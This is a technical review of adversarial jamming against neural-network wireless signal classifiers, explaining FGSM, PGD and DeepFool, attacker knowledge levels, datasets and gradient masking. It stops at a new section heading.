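# What an Attacker Knows: White-Box and Limited-Knowledge Adversarial Jamming of Wireless Signal Classifiers

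## Signal classifiers, adversarial jamming and the grades of attacker knowledge

A signal classifier is a program that takes a short stretch of received radio signal and names its type without decoding the message. Most research concerns recognising modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), for example, switches the wave between two phases, one for each value of a bit, while 64-QAM chooses among 64 combinations of amplitude and phase and so carries six bits at a time. Engineers used to recognise modulations with likelihood tests and hand-designed statistics, but more recently they have turned to neural networks trained on labelled examples. This has made classifiers vulnerable to adversarial jamming, in which an attacker transmits weak interference, computed from a network's internal calculations, that makes the classifier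 name the wrong type. The jamming works best when the attacker has a copy of the network. It becomes less effective as the attacker knows less, but the size of the drop varies greatly from one level of knowledge to the next.

### What the classifier takes in, and who uses the answer

A second task is to tell one wireless protocol from another. In the unlicensed 5 GHz band, Wi-Fi devices share frequencies with versions of the cellular technologies LTE (4G) and 5G New Radio. Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022), in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification*, point out that modulation recognition cannot separate the three, because they share several modulation schemes and occupy the same bandwidth. Older protocol detectors look for a distinctive feature, such as the period of the cyclic prefix, a short repeated piece of each transmitted symbol. These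 detectors fail when the protocols resemble each other (LTE's prefix length is one of those that 5G permits), and they need a long observation, whereas a neural network can classify a signal from a short one.

Several parties act on that answer. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, mention systems that share spectrum dynamically and regulators who enforce access to it, both of which need to know which emitters are present. Krunz and his co-authors at the University of Arizona add traffic estimation, the fair division of airtime and the detection of fake signals. An eavesdropper can also use the label as a first step towards demodulating an intercepted transmission. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, study that case, where the "adversary" is a transmitter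 trying to stay hidden, and they don't take sides. The terms "defender" and "attacker" therefore describe roles and imply no moral judgement. The defender is the receiver that runs the classifier, and the attacker is whoever transmits interference to mislead it.

The classifier takes I/Q samples as input. To produce them, a receiver compares the incoming wave with a reference wave and records, at each instant, how much of it is in step with the reference (the in-phase part, I) and how much is a quarter of a cycle out of step (the quadrature part, Q). Each sample is one pair of I and Q values, which together give the wave's amplitude and phase at that instant. The classifier receives a window of N consecutive samples as a table with two rows and N columns, so a window of 128 samples contains 256 numbers and a window of 512 contains 1,024.

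### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network turns this table into a label through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces scores for each possible type that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the type with the highest score.

Two families of network dominate the work on radio signals. A convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the window, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent network (RNN) processes the samples in order and carries forward a memory of earlier ones. It commonly uses long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, and a bidirectional LSTM layer processes the window in both directions. VT-CNN2, a convolutional network often used in this literature, has two convolutional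 layers, with 256 and 80 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. To classify protocols, the Arizona group's main recurrent classifier stacks three bidirectional LSTM layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and its convolutional classifier has two convolutional layers with 512 and 256 filters. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) report in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* that, with at most random noise in the signal, the recurrent classifier labels about 91% of windows correctly and the convolutional one 97%.

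The number, kind and order of the layers and the number of filters in each are hyperparameters, which a designer chooses before training begins. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's scores are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the score the network gives to the correct type, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly down its slope. Because the starting values are random, two runs with identical hyperparameters and data end with different weights, though often with nearly the same accuracy.

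Flowers and his co-authors describe an attack as the reverse of this process. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

### Burying a signal and changing its label

Ordinary jamming attacks the radio link itself. The jammer transmits noise strong enough to mask the signal, so the receiver cannot recover the bits and the classifier also fails. An adversarial perturbation is much weaker than the signal. The attacker shapes it so that the signal and perturbation together fall on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary between two signal types. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one, such as 16-QAM for a signal that is really QPSK, a four-phase scheme.

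The message may well survive even when the classifier is fooled. Flowers and his co-authors, whose adversary wants a friendly receiver to read the transmission, therefore count bit errors as well as wrong labels. They also use "jamming signal" and "perturbation" interchangeably, because both are signals deliberately crafted to impair a receiver's operation. The usage is reasonable, but it can suggest more damage than has occurred. A receiver with a fooled classifier can no longer identify what is on the air, but whether it has also lost the link has to be measured separately.

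The two kinds of jamming differ most in how much power they need. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018), the starting point for much later work on modulation classifiers, found computed perturbations far more damaging than Gaussian noise of equal power. In the Arizona protocol experiments, at a perturbation power about a tenth of the signal's, random noise left the recurrent classifier at 90.5% accuracy, while a perturbation computed with full knowledge of the network reduced it to 10.8%. Guessing among three protocols would be right a third of the time, so accuracy this low means that the perturbation pushes signals towards wrong labels rather than just making them harder to classify.

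### The received signal

Three things add up at the defender's antenna. In the model that the Arizona group and most others use, the defender receives

y = Hₜ x + Hₐ η + n

Here x is the legitimate signal and Hₜ is the channel it travels through from its transmitter. The perturbation η travels from the attacker to the defender through a different channel, Hₐ. The last term, n, is additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN), the random noise from the receiver and its surroundings. A channel weakens a signal and shifts its phase. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) represents this effect as one complex factor for each sample and models the attacker's channel with distance, obstacles and the random fading that reflections cause. Zhang and colleagues add a time lag τ, since the perturbation may reach the defender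 earlier or later than the piece of signal the attacker computed it for.

The formula omits a third channel, which runs from the legitimate transmitter to the attacker. The attacker has to listen before computing anything, so it receives a version of x with different distortion and noise.

Much published work simplifies the formula. Sadeghi and Larsson add the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. In its 2021 and 2022 papers, the Arizona group assumes the attacker is close enough to the defender that Hₐη ≈ η. Flowers and his co-authors sort attacks by where the perturbation enters. In a "direct access" attack, it enters inside the defender's processing chain. In a "self protect" attack, the legitimate transmitter adds it to its own signal. In a "cover" attack, which includes jamming, a separate device sends it. A simulation that drops Hₐ and τ in effect tests direct access. It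 measures the classifier's worst-case vulnerability but gives little indication of what an attacker some distance away could achieve.

### Budget and power

The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest value that any single component of η may take, positive or negative. In a window of 128 samples, each of the 256 numbers may move by at most ε. Engineers prefer to speak of power, and the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) translates one into the other:

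SPR = 10 log₁₀ (E(x) / E(η)) decibels

E(x) is the average energy per sample of the signal the defender receives without an attack, and E(η) is the same average for the perturbation the attacker generates, before it passes through its channel. A higher SPR means a weaker perturbation, with a tenth of the signal's power at 10 dB and a hundredth at 20 dB.

The simplest way to compute a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), sets every component to +ε or −ε, so each I/Q sample of the perturbation has energy ε² + ε² = 2ε². Doubling ε quadruples this energy and so lowers the SPR by 10 log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6.02 dB. *Intelligent Jamming of Deep Neural Network Based Signal Classification for Shared Spectrum* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2021) reports measured SPRs that closely follow this rule, with 24.14 dB at ε = 0.05, 18.32 dB at 0.1 and 12.10 dB at 0.2. In 2024 the same three authors wrote that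 the relation between ε and the SPR has no closed form, because the signal's energy varies from window to window. Flowers and his co-authors derive one by fixing the signal's average energy per symbol at one.

Some papers compare the perturbation with the noise instead. Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) minus the SPR. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with an SPR of 10 dB is as strong as the noise. They call perturbations no stronger than the noise "(quasi) imperceptible". The Arizona group sets its threshold at an SPR of 10 dB regardless of the noise, because one published detector can find interference at that level. Both thresholds are conventions, since Sadeghi and Larsson's isn't based on a detector and the Arizona group's would change with a better one.

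A value of ε can't be interpreted without the scale of the data. An SPR of 10 dB corresponds to ε near 0.25 for the Arizona group's protocol signals and near 0.002 for the modulation signals, whose recorded amplitudes are much smaller. The documentation is not a reliable guide to this scale. O'Shea and West write that they scaled every 128-sample window of the modulation set to unit energy, which would make the typical amplitude about 0.09. But an SPR of 10 dB at ε = 0.002 implies an amplitude of about 0.009, so converting ε to power from the written description would give an error of about 20 dB.

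### The two datasets

The modulation set is RML2016.10a, which O'Shea and West produced with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software-defined radio. It covers eleven modulations, eight of them digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK, GFSK and PAM4) and three analogue (WBFM, AM-SSB and AM-DSB). Each modulation has 1,000 windows of 128 samples at each of 20 noise levels, for a total of 220,000 windows. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all symbols are equally likely, and the analogue signals carry a podcast episode. Simulated channels add clock drift, frequency offsets, fading, echoes and AWGN.

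Researchers still test new classifiers on this set, as in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026). Work on attacks and defences still uses both the data and the classifier. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) pairs RML2016.10a with VT-CNN2, as Sadeghi and Larsson did seven years earlier. This makes results easy to compare, but they also share the set's defects. Every signal in it is synthetic, and *MIGOU-MOD*, which presents a set of signals recorded over the air, reports an error in RML2016.10a's amplitude modulations that later versions corrected. Papers also disagree slightly on the set's noise levels. Sadeghi and Larsson give −20 to 18 dB, as do the 2025 and 2026 papers, while the Arizona papers give −18 to 20 dB, apparently by mistake.

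The Arizona group generated its protocol dataset with Matlab's toolboxes for Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G. It has about 15,000 windows of 512 samples, about 5,000 for each protocol, all on a 20 MHz channel with AWGN at a single SNR of 15 dB and no fading. Each protocol appears in only one configuration (Wi-Fi with BPSK, LTE with 64-QAM and 5G with QPSK), so a classifier could reach high accuracy from whatever distinguishes those three settings, without learning anything general about the protocols. The group cut the windows by sliding along the waveform one sample at a time, so neighbouring windows share 511 of their 512 samples. If the 5,000 windows of a protocol are consecutive, they span only 5,511 samples, and a random split into training and test sets would put near-copies in both. This would affect both the accuracy without an attack and how much an attacker gains from having "the training data".

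### What an attacker may know

Eight kinds of knowledge matter, and an attacker can have some without the others.

- The weights. With these the attacker can compute the defender's own gradient.
- The layer sizes, meaning the number of filters or units in each layer.
- The layer structure: how many layers there are, of what kinds and in what order.
- The network type, convolutional or recurrent.
- The training data. In image recognition researchers often assume that both sides have the same pictures. A radio attacker who records the same transmissions gets them through another channel.
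- The current signal, which is the particular window that the perturbation will meet. An attacker without it has to send a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern meant to work on most inputs.
- The channel from the attacker to the defender, which can weaken a perturbation or turn it in a harmless direction.
- The timing, so that each component of the perturbation lands on the sample for which the attacker computed it.

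The first four kinds of knowledge are nested. An attacker who knows a network's weights also knows its layer sizes, the sizes reveal the structure, and the structure reveals the type. The other four concern things outside the network, so an attacker could have a perfect copy of the classifier and know nothing about the channel. The list leaves out access to the classifier's answers, where an attacker has it, because it is a way of acquiring knowledge.

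The Arizona group tested these grades of attacker knowledge in a series of experiments. Its white-box attacker has the trained classifier and the training data, and in the 2021 paper also the seeds that fix the random starting weights. Each limited-knowledge attacker has to train a substitute classifier and compute the perturbation on that. The 2021 and 2022 papers label these attacks (a) to (e), and the 2024 paper renames them.

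| Attack (2024) | Earlier label | What the attacker lacks | Substitute classifier in the protocol experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (a) | The weights | The defender's design, trained from a different random seed |
| A2 | (b) | The weights and layer sizes | The same layers in the same order, with the filter or unit numbers of the first two exchanged |
| A3 | (c) | The weights, layer sizes and layer structure | The same type of network with one layer fewer |
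| A4 | (d) | All of these and the network type | A convolutional network against a recurrent defender, or the reverse |
| Atr | (e) | The defender's training data, and therefore the weights | A network trained on the attacker's own reception of the transmissions |

The grades of attacker knowledge are defined more broadly than they were tested. An attacker who did not know the defender's layer sizes would have to guess them and could be far off, but the simulated A2 attacker has the two correct sizes in the wrong order. Krunz and colleagues list filter number, kernel size (the length of a filter) and stride (the step by which it moves) among the things that attacker (b) might not know, but they vary only the filter number. Similarly, attack A3 tests only one missing layer, and Atr tests only a different draw of noise, with the same transmitted bits and SNR. The measured losses of effect apply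 to these particular differences, and a worse guess might weaken the attack more.

The knowledge that attackers keep matters as much as the knowledge they lose. All of them, from A1 to A4, train on the defender's data. The loss given for these attacks takes as input the signal the defender receives, so the attacker also has the current signal. The basic comparisons also assume perfect timing. Even in A4, where the 2024 paper says the attacker "knows nothing about the defender's classifier", the attacker still largely has four of the eight items.

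### White, gray and black boxes

Most of the literature uses two or three colour labels instead of such a scale. Flowers et al. call an attack white-box if the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learned weights, and black-box if the attacker has full access to the training dataset but doesn't know the architecture or the weights. They also describe an attacker who has the architecture and the data but not the weights, though they don't give this case a colour label.

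*Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, a review of the field by Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), defines the grades of attacker knowledge differently. A white-box attacker has the trained model, the training data and the current input, and must also know the channel for an over-the-air attack. A black-box attacker has neither the data nor the model. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, and the review's wireless example is an attacker who knows only an estimate of the channel or its statistical distribution. Kim and colleagues examine such an attacker but call the attack white-box "with limited channel information".

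The schemes classify the attacks in the Arizona series very differently. In attack A4, the attacker has the training data but doesn't know the classifier. This is a black-box attack by the definition of Flowers and his co-authors, but not by a strict reading of Adesina and colleagues, because the attacker has the data. A1 is an intermediate case with no colour label in the first scheme and gray-box in the second. Sadeghi and Larsson define black-box as no knowledge of the classifier "or limited knowledge", which would also include A1, although its attacker lacks only the outcome of a random start. Two "black-box" success rates from different papers can thus describe attackers with very different resources, so they can't be usefully compared without checking what each attacker knew.

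Recent work has not settled what "black-box" means. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026), which studies systems that infer people's movements from their effect on Wi-Fi signals, includes a "black-box" method among its comparisons. The attacker in that method works from a substitute classifier but has the complete record of channel measurements for the activity under attack.

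## The white-box attack and why it is the strongest case

A white-box attacker has the defender's trained network and can calculate how any change in the input would affect its scores. Other attackers have to infer this from a different network. The Arizona group tested three methods from image research, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, that use this calculation to produce a perturbation.

### FGSM: one step along the gradient

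The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label gives little guidance on how to change the input, because it stays the same under most small changes and then flips abruptly. The loss changes smoothly, so FGSM and PGD increase the loss instead. With three protocols and the cross-entropy loss, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, because the correct protocol then scores more than one half. A loss above 1.10 guarantees a wrong label, because the correct protocol then scores less than one third.

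Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from the simplest approximation to the loss. Let x be the window the defender receives, y its true type and θ the network's weights. The gradient g of the loss L with respect to the input has one slope for each number in the window: g₁ for the first, g₂ for the second and so on up to g_d, where d is 1,024 for the protocol signals. For a small perturbation η,

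L(x + η, y; θ) ≈ L(x, y; θ) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_dη_d

This is the first-order expansion of the loss, which treats the loss as a plane with the slopes measured at x. The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no component of η exceeds ε in size. Each term contains only one component, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation and its gain in loss are therefore

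η = ε sign(g), gain = ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

For a network with four inputs, a gradient of (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying each component of the perturbation by the matching component of the gradient gives 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the loss rises by 0.10. This multiplies the correct type's score by about 0.90, which would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.45.

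This gain is small, but real windows have far more than four inputs. Goodfellow and his co-authors point out that the gain grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. If the slopes in a 1,024-number window had the same average size as those in the example, the first-order gain would be 25.6 rather than 0.10.

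Besides the signal, the attacker needs the classifier's weights and the signal's true type y for this calculation. The weights are needed because the slopes come from backpropagation, the same backward pass through the layers that training uses. Zhang and colleagues use the true y in their white-box formula and note that a limited-knowledge attacker has to estimate y with its own classifier.

The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each component separately. If the budget limited total energy instead, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient itself. In the example, such a perturbation with the same energy as the FGSM one gains about 0.11 instead of 0.10, but its largest component is 0.15, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. FGSM is therefore the best first-order perturbation under a per-component limit, but it is slightly less effective than the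 best one for a given transmit power.

### Why noise of equal power does so little

Suppose the attacker in the four-input example tossed a coin for each sign. Of the sixteen possible patterns, one is the FGSM perturbation, which gains 0.10, and its opposite loses 0.10. The other fourteen also form pairs of opposites whose gains and losses cancel, so the average gain is zero. A typical gain or loss, measured as the root mean square, is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, or about 0.055.

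Random signs have a fair chance of doing noticeable damage with four inputs, but almost none with 1,024. If all the slopes have the same size s, the computed perturbation gains 1,024εs. The contributions of a random perturbation mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of size √1,024 εs = 32εs. This is 1/32 of the computed gain and is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. AWGN of equal power does no better than random signs, because the typical gain depends only on the power in each component. To match even the size of the computed gain, the noise would need 32 times the amplitude and therefore 1,024 times the power, or 30 dB more.

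The figure of 1/32 is the attacker's best case. Real slopes are unequal, and the more they concentrate on a few samples, the less the attacker gains by computing the signs. A modulation window has 256 numbers, so its limit is 1/16.

Goodfellow and his co-authors found evidence that random noise rarely points in the harmful direction. Their classifier of handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of images with an FGSM perturbation. When they trained the same kind of network with random noise of size ε in every image, it still mislabelled 86.2% of the FGSM images. Training on FGSM perturbations reduced the error to 17.9%. So a network can be trained on random noise and gain little protection against a computed perturbation of the same size.

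All of this relies on approximating the loss as a plane. For logistic regression, which classifies with a single weighted sum, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation. In an example from the same paper, it raised such a model's error rate at distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, including those with LSTM layers, also behave nearly linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this, finding that image classifiers were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The formula for the gain is therefore reliable only for very small budgets. At the budgets in the radio experiments, it explains why a computed perturbation should beat noise, but measuring the size of the advantage requires testing the network.

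### PGD: many small steps

FGSM uses slopes measured at one point. Once the perturbation has moved the input, some slopes will have changed, and a few may have changed sign, so that part of the perturbation now works against the attacker. PGD deals with this by taking smaller steps and measuring the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM and PGD as two attempts at the same problem, which is to find the highest loss among all the perturbations that the budget allows. One step of PGD is

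xₜ₊₁ = Π (xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y; θ)))

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient at the current point xₜ. The projection Π moves any component that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range.

In the four-input example, with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.06, the first step gives the perturbation (0.06, −0.06, 0.06, 0.06). Suppose the fourth slope turns negative at this point. The second step then gives (0.12, −0.12, 0.12, 0), which projection cuts back to (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, 0). A third step would make the fourth component negative. FGSM would have left it at +0.1, where it lowers the loss.

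Each step needs a new gradient at a point the attacker didn't know in advance, so the attacker must have the network itself, not just a record of its gradients at the original signals. Twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

The step size α also affects how much damage PGD does. Zhang and colleagues compared step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on their recurrent classifier at ε = 0.15, and the smallest did the most damage after ten steps. One reason is that when α is at least 2ε, a single step takes any component across its whole allowed range, and projection then sets it to exactly +ε or −ε, so PGD never reaches the values in between. On the modulation data, the group tried steps from 0.001 to 0.005 at ε = 0.0025. But when it compared PGD with FGSM at an SNR of 16 dB, it used α = 0.01 with budgets of 0.005 or less, so the step was always at least twice the budget. Its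 limited-knowledge PGD tests used the same step at ε = 0.001, which is ten times the budget. The results with α = 0.01 probably understate what PGD can do.

Even well-tuned PGD may not find the best perturbation. Mądry and his co-authors started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search might have missed an isolated point with a much higher loss. A later paper, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020), proves that, with a small enough budget and some further assumptions, PGD very probably ends close to a local optimum, a point with a higher loss than those immediately around it but not necessarily the highest overall.

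### DeepFool: the shortest way to a wrong label

FGSM and PGD start from a budget and look for the most damage. DeepFool starts from the damage, a changed label, and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier that separates two types by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way there is the perpendicular:

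r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A neural network has a curved boundary for each pair of types, so DeepFool repeats this step on a linear approximation.

1. At the current point, it takes every rival type k and computes the gap f′ₖ, the network's output for k minus its output for the original label. It also computes w′ₖ, the gradient of that gap.
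2. It estimates the distance to each rival's boundary as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖ and selects the nearest rival.
3. It moves the input by |f′ₖ| w′ₖ / ‖w′ₖ‖², which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear.
4. If the label has not changed, it returns to the first step. Otherwise it adds up all the moves.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors then lengthen the total by 2%, because the method tends to stop on the boundary rather than beyond it.

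With four inputs again, suppose one rival type is 0.06 behind the leading type and the gradient of the gap is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with length 0.55. The boundary with this rival is 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 0.11 away. A second rival is 0.12 behind with a gradient of length 1, so its boundary is 0.12 away. DeepFool selects the first because it is closer and moves the input by (0.08, −0.06, 0.04, 0.02), which closes the gap of 0.06 exactly.

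DeepFool needs more information from the network than the other two methods. At every step, it needs the output for every type and a separate gradient for each, whereas FGSM needs one gradient of one loss. On a small digit classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors measured 110 milliseconds per image for DeepFool and 20 for FGSM, but DeepFool's perturbations had on average a fifth of the amplitude of FGSM's. The method is greedy, since it takes the nearest boundary at each step without looking further ahead, and its inventors don't claim that it finds the smallest possible perturbation.

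Zhang and colleagues' printed listing selects the rival differently from the original. It divides the gap by the squared length of the gradient, which doesn't give a distance. In the example, this gives 0.20 for the first rival and 0.12 for the second, so the rule would select the second although its boundary is further away. They also define the goal as making the largest component of the perturbation as small as possible, but use the step that minimises total energy. The original paper has a separate step for that goal, which would move every component by 0.06 in the example. If the group's code follows the printed listing, its DeepFool uses somewhat more power than necessary.

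### What the attacks did to the protocol classifiers

For the main recurrent classifier, about 91% accurate without an attack, Zhang and colleagues give these accuracies under white-box attack:

| White-box attack | SPR | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 24.14 dB | 62.03% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 18.11 dB | 44.49% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 14.60 dB | 28.74% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.20 | 12.10 dB | 12.82% |
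| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 10.17 dB | 10.97% |
| DeepFool | 12.12 dB | 8.13% |

(The SPR at ε = 0.10 was 18.32 dB in the 2021 paper. The newer value fits the rule that doubling ε costs 6.02 dB, so the older one is probably a slip.)

The weakest of these perturbations has about 1/260 of the signal's power, yet it lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 29 percentage points. At ε = 0.15, accuracy falls below the 33% expected from guessing. The signals have an SNR of 15 dB, so the perturbation at that budget is only about as strong as the random noise that the classifier already handles.

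From ε = 0.20 to 0.25, the power rises by more than half, but accuracy drops by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues say that accuracy levels off above 0.2 for all four of their protocol classifiers. This may reflect a weakness of FGSM rather than a strength of the networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found image datasets on which FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image, even with a very large ε. A single step in a fixed direction can overshoot the region where the label is wrong. PGD, which can change direction between steps, left the recurrent classifier with lower accuracy than FGSM did at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3.

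DeepFool and FGSM at ε = 0.20 use almost the same average power but distribute it differently. FGSM gives every window the same energy. DeepFool uses little energy on windows close to a decision boundary and more on those that the classifier labels with confidence, so it can exceed 0.2 in some components where FGSM can't. This is a legitimate advantage at equal average power, but the result does not show that DeepFool would do better under a strict limit for each window.

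DeepFool is meant to continue until the label changes, yet the classifier keeps 8.13% accuracy under attack. The likely reason is that it mislabels about 9% of windows without an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that running DeepFool on a mislabelled input can correct the label. This would happen often with only three protocols, because one of the two other labels is always the right one. Corrected mistakes could account for nearly all of the remaining accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues don't report a breakdown. If so, an attacker who left the mislabelled windows alone would bring accuracy close to zero.

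The wrong labels follow a pattern. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that a second recurrent classifier dropped to 8.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3. It labelled 92% of the LTE windows as 5G and every Wi-Fi window as either LTE or 5G.

The convolutional classifier was the most accurate of the four without an attack, at 97%, but the least accurate under white-box FGSM once ε exceeded 0.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an accurate classifier is not necessarily a robust one. The results clearly support that, but they can't establish that convolutional networks in general are more fragile than recurrent ones. The experiment compares one convolutional design with three recurrent ones, and only under FGSM, because the group ran its white-box PGD and DeepFool tests on protocol data against the recurrent classifier alone. The recurrent networks might withstand FGSM's single step better but lose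 just as much accuracy under a stronger method.

### Why less knowledge can't help

The 2021 paper calls the white-box attack the worst case for the defender, and a short argument supports this without any experiment. Fix the power the attacker may use, the signal, the channel and the timing. Together these determine a set S of perturbations that could reach the defender. The set is the same for every attacker, since knowing more about the network does not make a transmitter stronger. A less informed attacker picks some member of S, which we can call η′, by whatever method it likes. A white-box attacker can search S for the member with the highest loss on the defender's own network, and by definition

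max over η in S of L(x + η, y; θ) ≥ L(x + η′, y; θ)

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as any attack by someone who knows less, whether one measures strength by loss or by the number of wrong labels.

The argument can also be put in terms of what the white-box attacker does. It can copy the other attacker's whole procedure, including training a substitute classifier and computing a perturbation on that. It can then try the result on the defender's real network, compare it with the perturbations from FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and transmit whichever works best. An attacker without the network has no such test and must send its perturbation blind. (This assumes that the attacker can't watch how the defender reacts.)

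This makes the white-box case useful to a defender even if no real attacker will ever have the weights. If a classifier kept 70% accuracy under the best white-box attack at a given power, no attacker with the same power, signal, channel and timing could push it below 70%, whatever they knew about it. Mądry and his co-authors built their defence on this idea, training the network so that even the highest loss in S is small, which would rule out every attack in S.

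An attacker who has the exact weights but doesn't know the channel may do worse than one who has a rough substitute for the network and knows the channel. Even "full knowledge" excludes random values that haven't been drawn yet. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give their white-box attacker the network and any defence around it, but only the distribution of the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw during use. Noise in a radio receiver is also random, and a transmitter can't know it beforehand, so a real white-box attacker can at most maximise the average loss over the noise.

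### When a white-box attack does worse

The argument concerns the best member of S, but no algorithm is certain to find it. A measured white-box accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. At ε = 0.15, FGSM reduces the recurrent classifier's accuracy to 28.74%. PGD reduces it further within the same budget, so a defender who tested only FGSM would overestimate the worst-case accuracy.

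The error can be much larger if the network's gradients are misleading. For example, a receiver might round every I/Q value to one of a few coarse levels before classifying the signal. Between two levels, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then computes a perturbation of zero, and the white-box attack appears to fail. Another attacker could train a substitute classifier without the rounding step. Its gradients are informative, so a perturbation computed from them can push the real signal across the rounding levels and change the label. The attacker with less knowledge can then do better, but only because the white-box attacker used its knowledge badly.

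Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and his co-authors use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design causes it, and they distinguish three causes. The gradient may not exist or may be wrong, as with rounding. It may change at random from one calculation to the next because the defence is randomised. Or it may shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes back through a very long chain of calculations.

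None of these protects the network for long. Against rounding and similar steps, Athalye and his co-authors leave the forward pass unchanged but replace the step on the backward pass with a smooth approximation, often one that passes the value through unchanged. Against randomness they average the gradient over many draws, and against long chains they rewrite the problem in other variables. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Four of them kept no accuracy within the perturbation limits their designers had set.

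Athalye and his co-authors therefore treat it as a warning when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. They list several others:

- A one-step method such as FGSM does better than a repeated one such as PGD.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Random trials within the budget find wrong labels where gradient methods find none.

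These symptoms are not proof, because a transferred perturbation can also outperform the white-box attack when the white-box attacker chose a poor step size or stopped too soon. Whatever the cause, the white-box figure does not measure the worst case, and the tester should improve the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

The Arizona protocol results appear sound by these standards. PGD did more damage than FGSM to the recurrent classifier at the budgets tested, accuracy always fell as power increased, and none of the limited-knowledge FGSM attacks at ε = 0.20 did as much damage as the white-box one. Only the levelling-off above 0.2 resembles one of the warning signs, and DeepFool pushed accuracy below that level at similar power. These results are as expected for ordinary networks with no defence that could hide their gradients.

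The argument also cannot be used to rank two attackers who both lack the network, such as one who knows the layer structure and one who knows only the network type. Although the better-informed attacker could in principle imitate the other, as a white-box attacker can, each attacker in the experiments trains one substitute and uses whatever perturbation it produces. Neither can check the result against the defender's network. The substitute whose design is closer to that of the defender's classifier may have less similar gradients. With DeepFool, Zhang and colleagues found that A3 did more damage than A2, although its attacker knew less.

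## Why a perturbation made on a substitute classifier can still work

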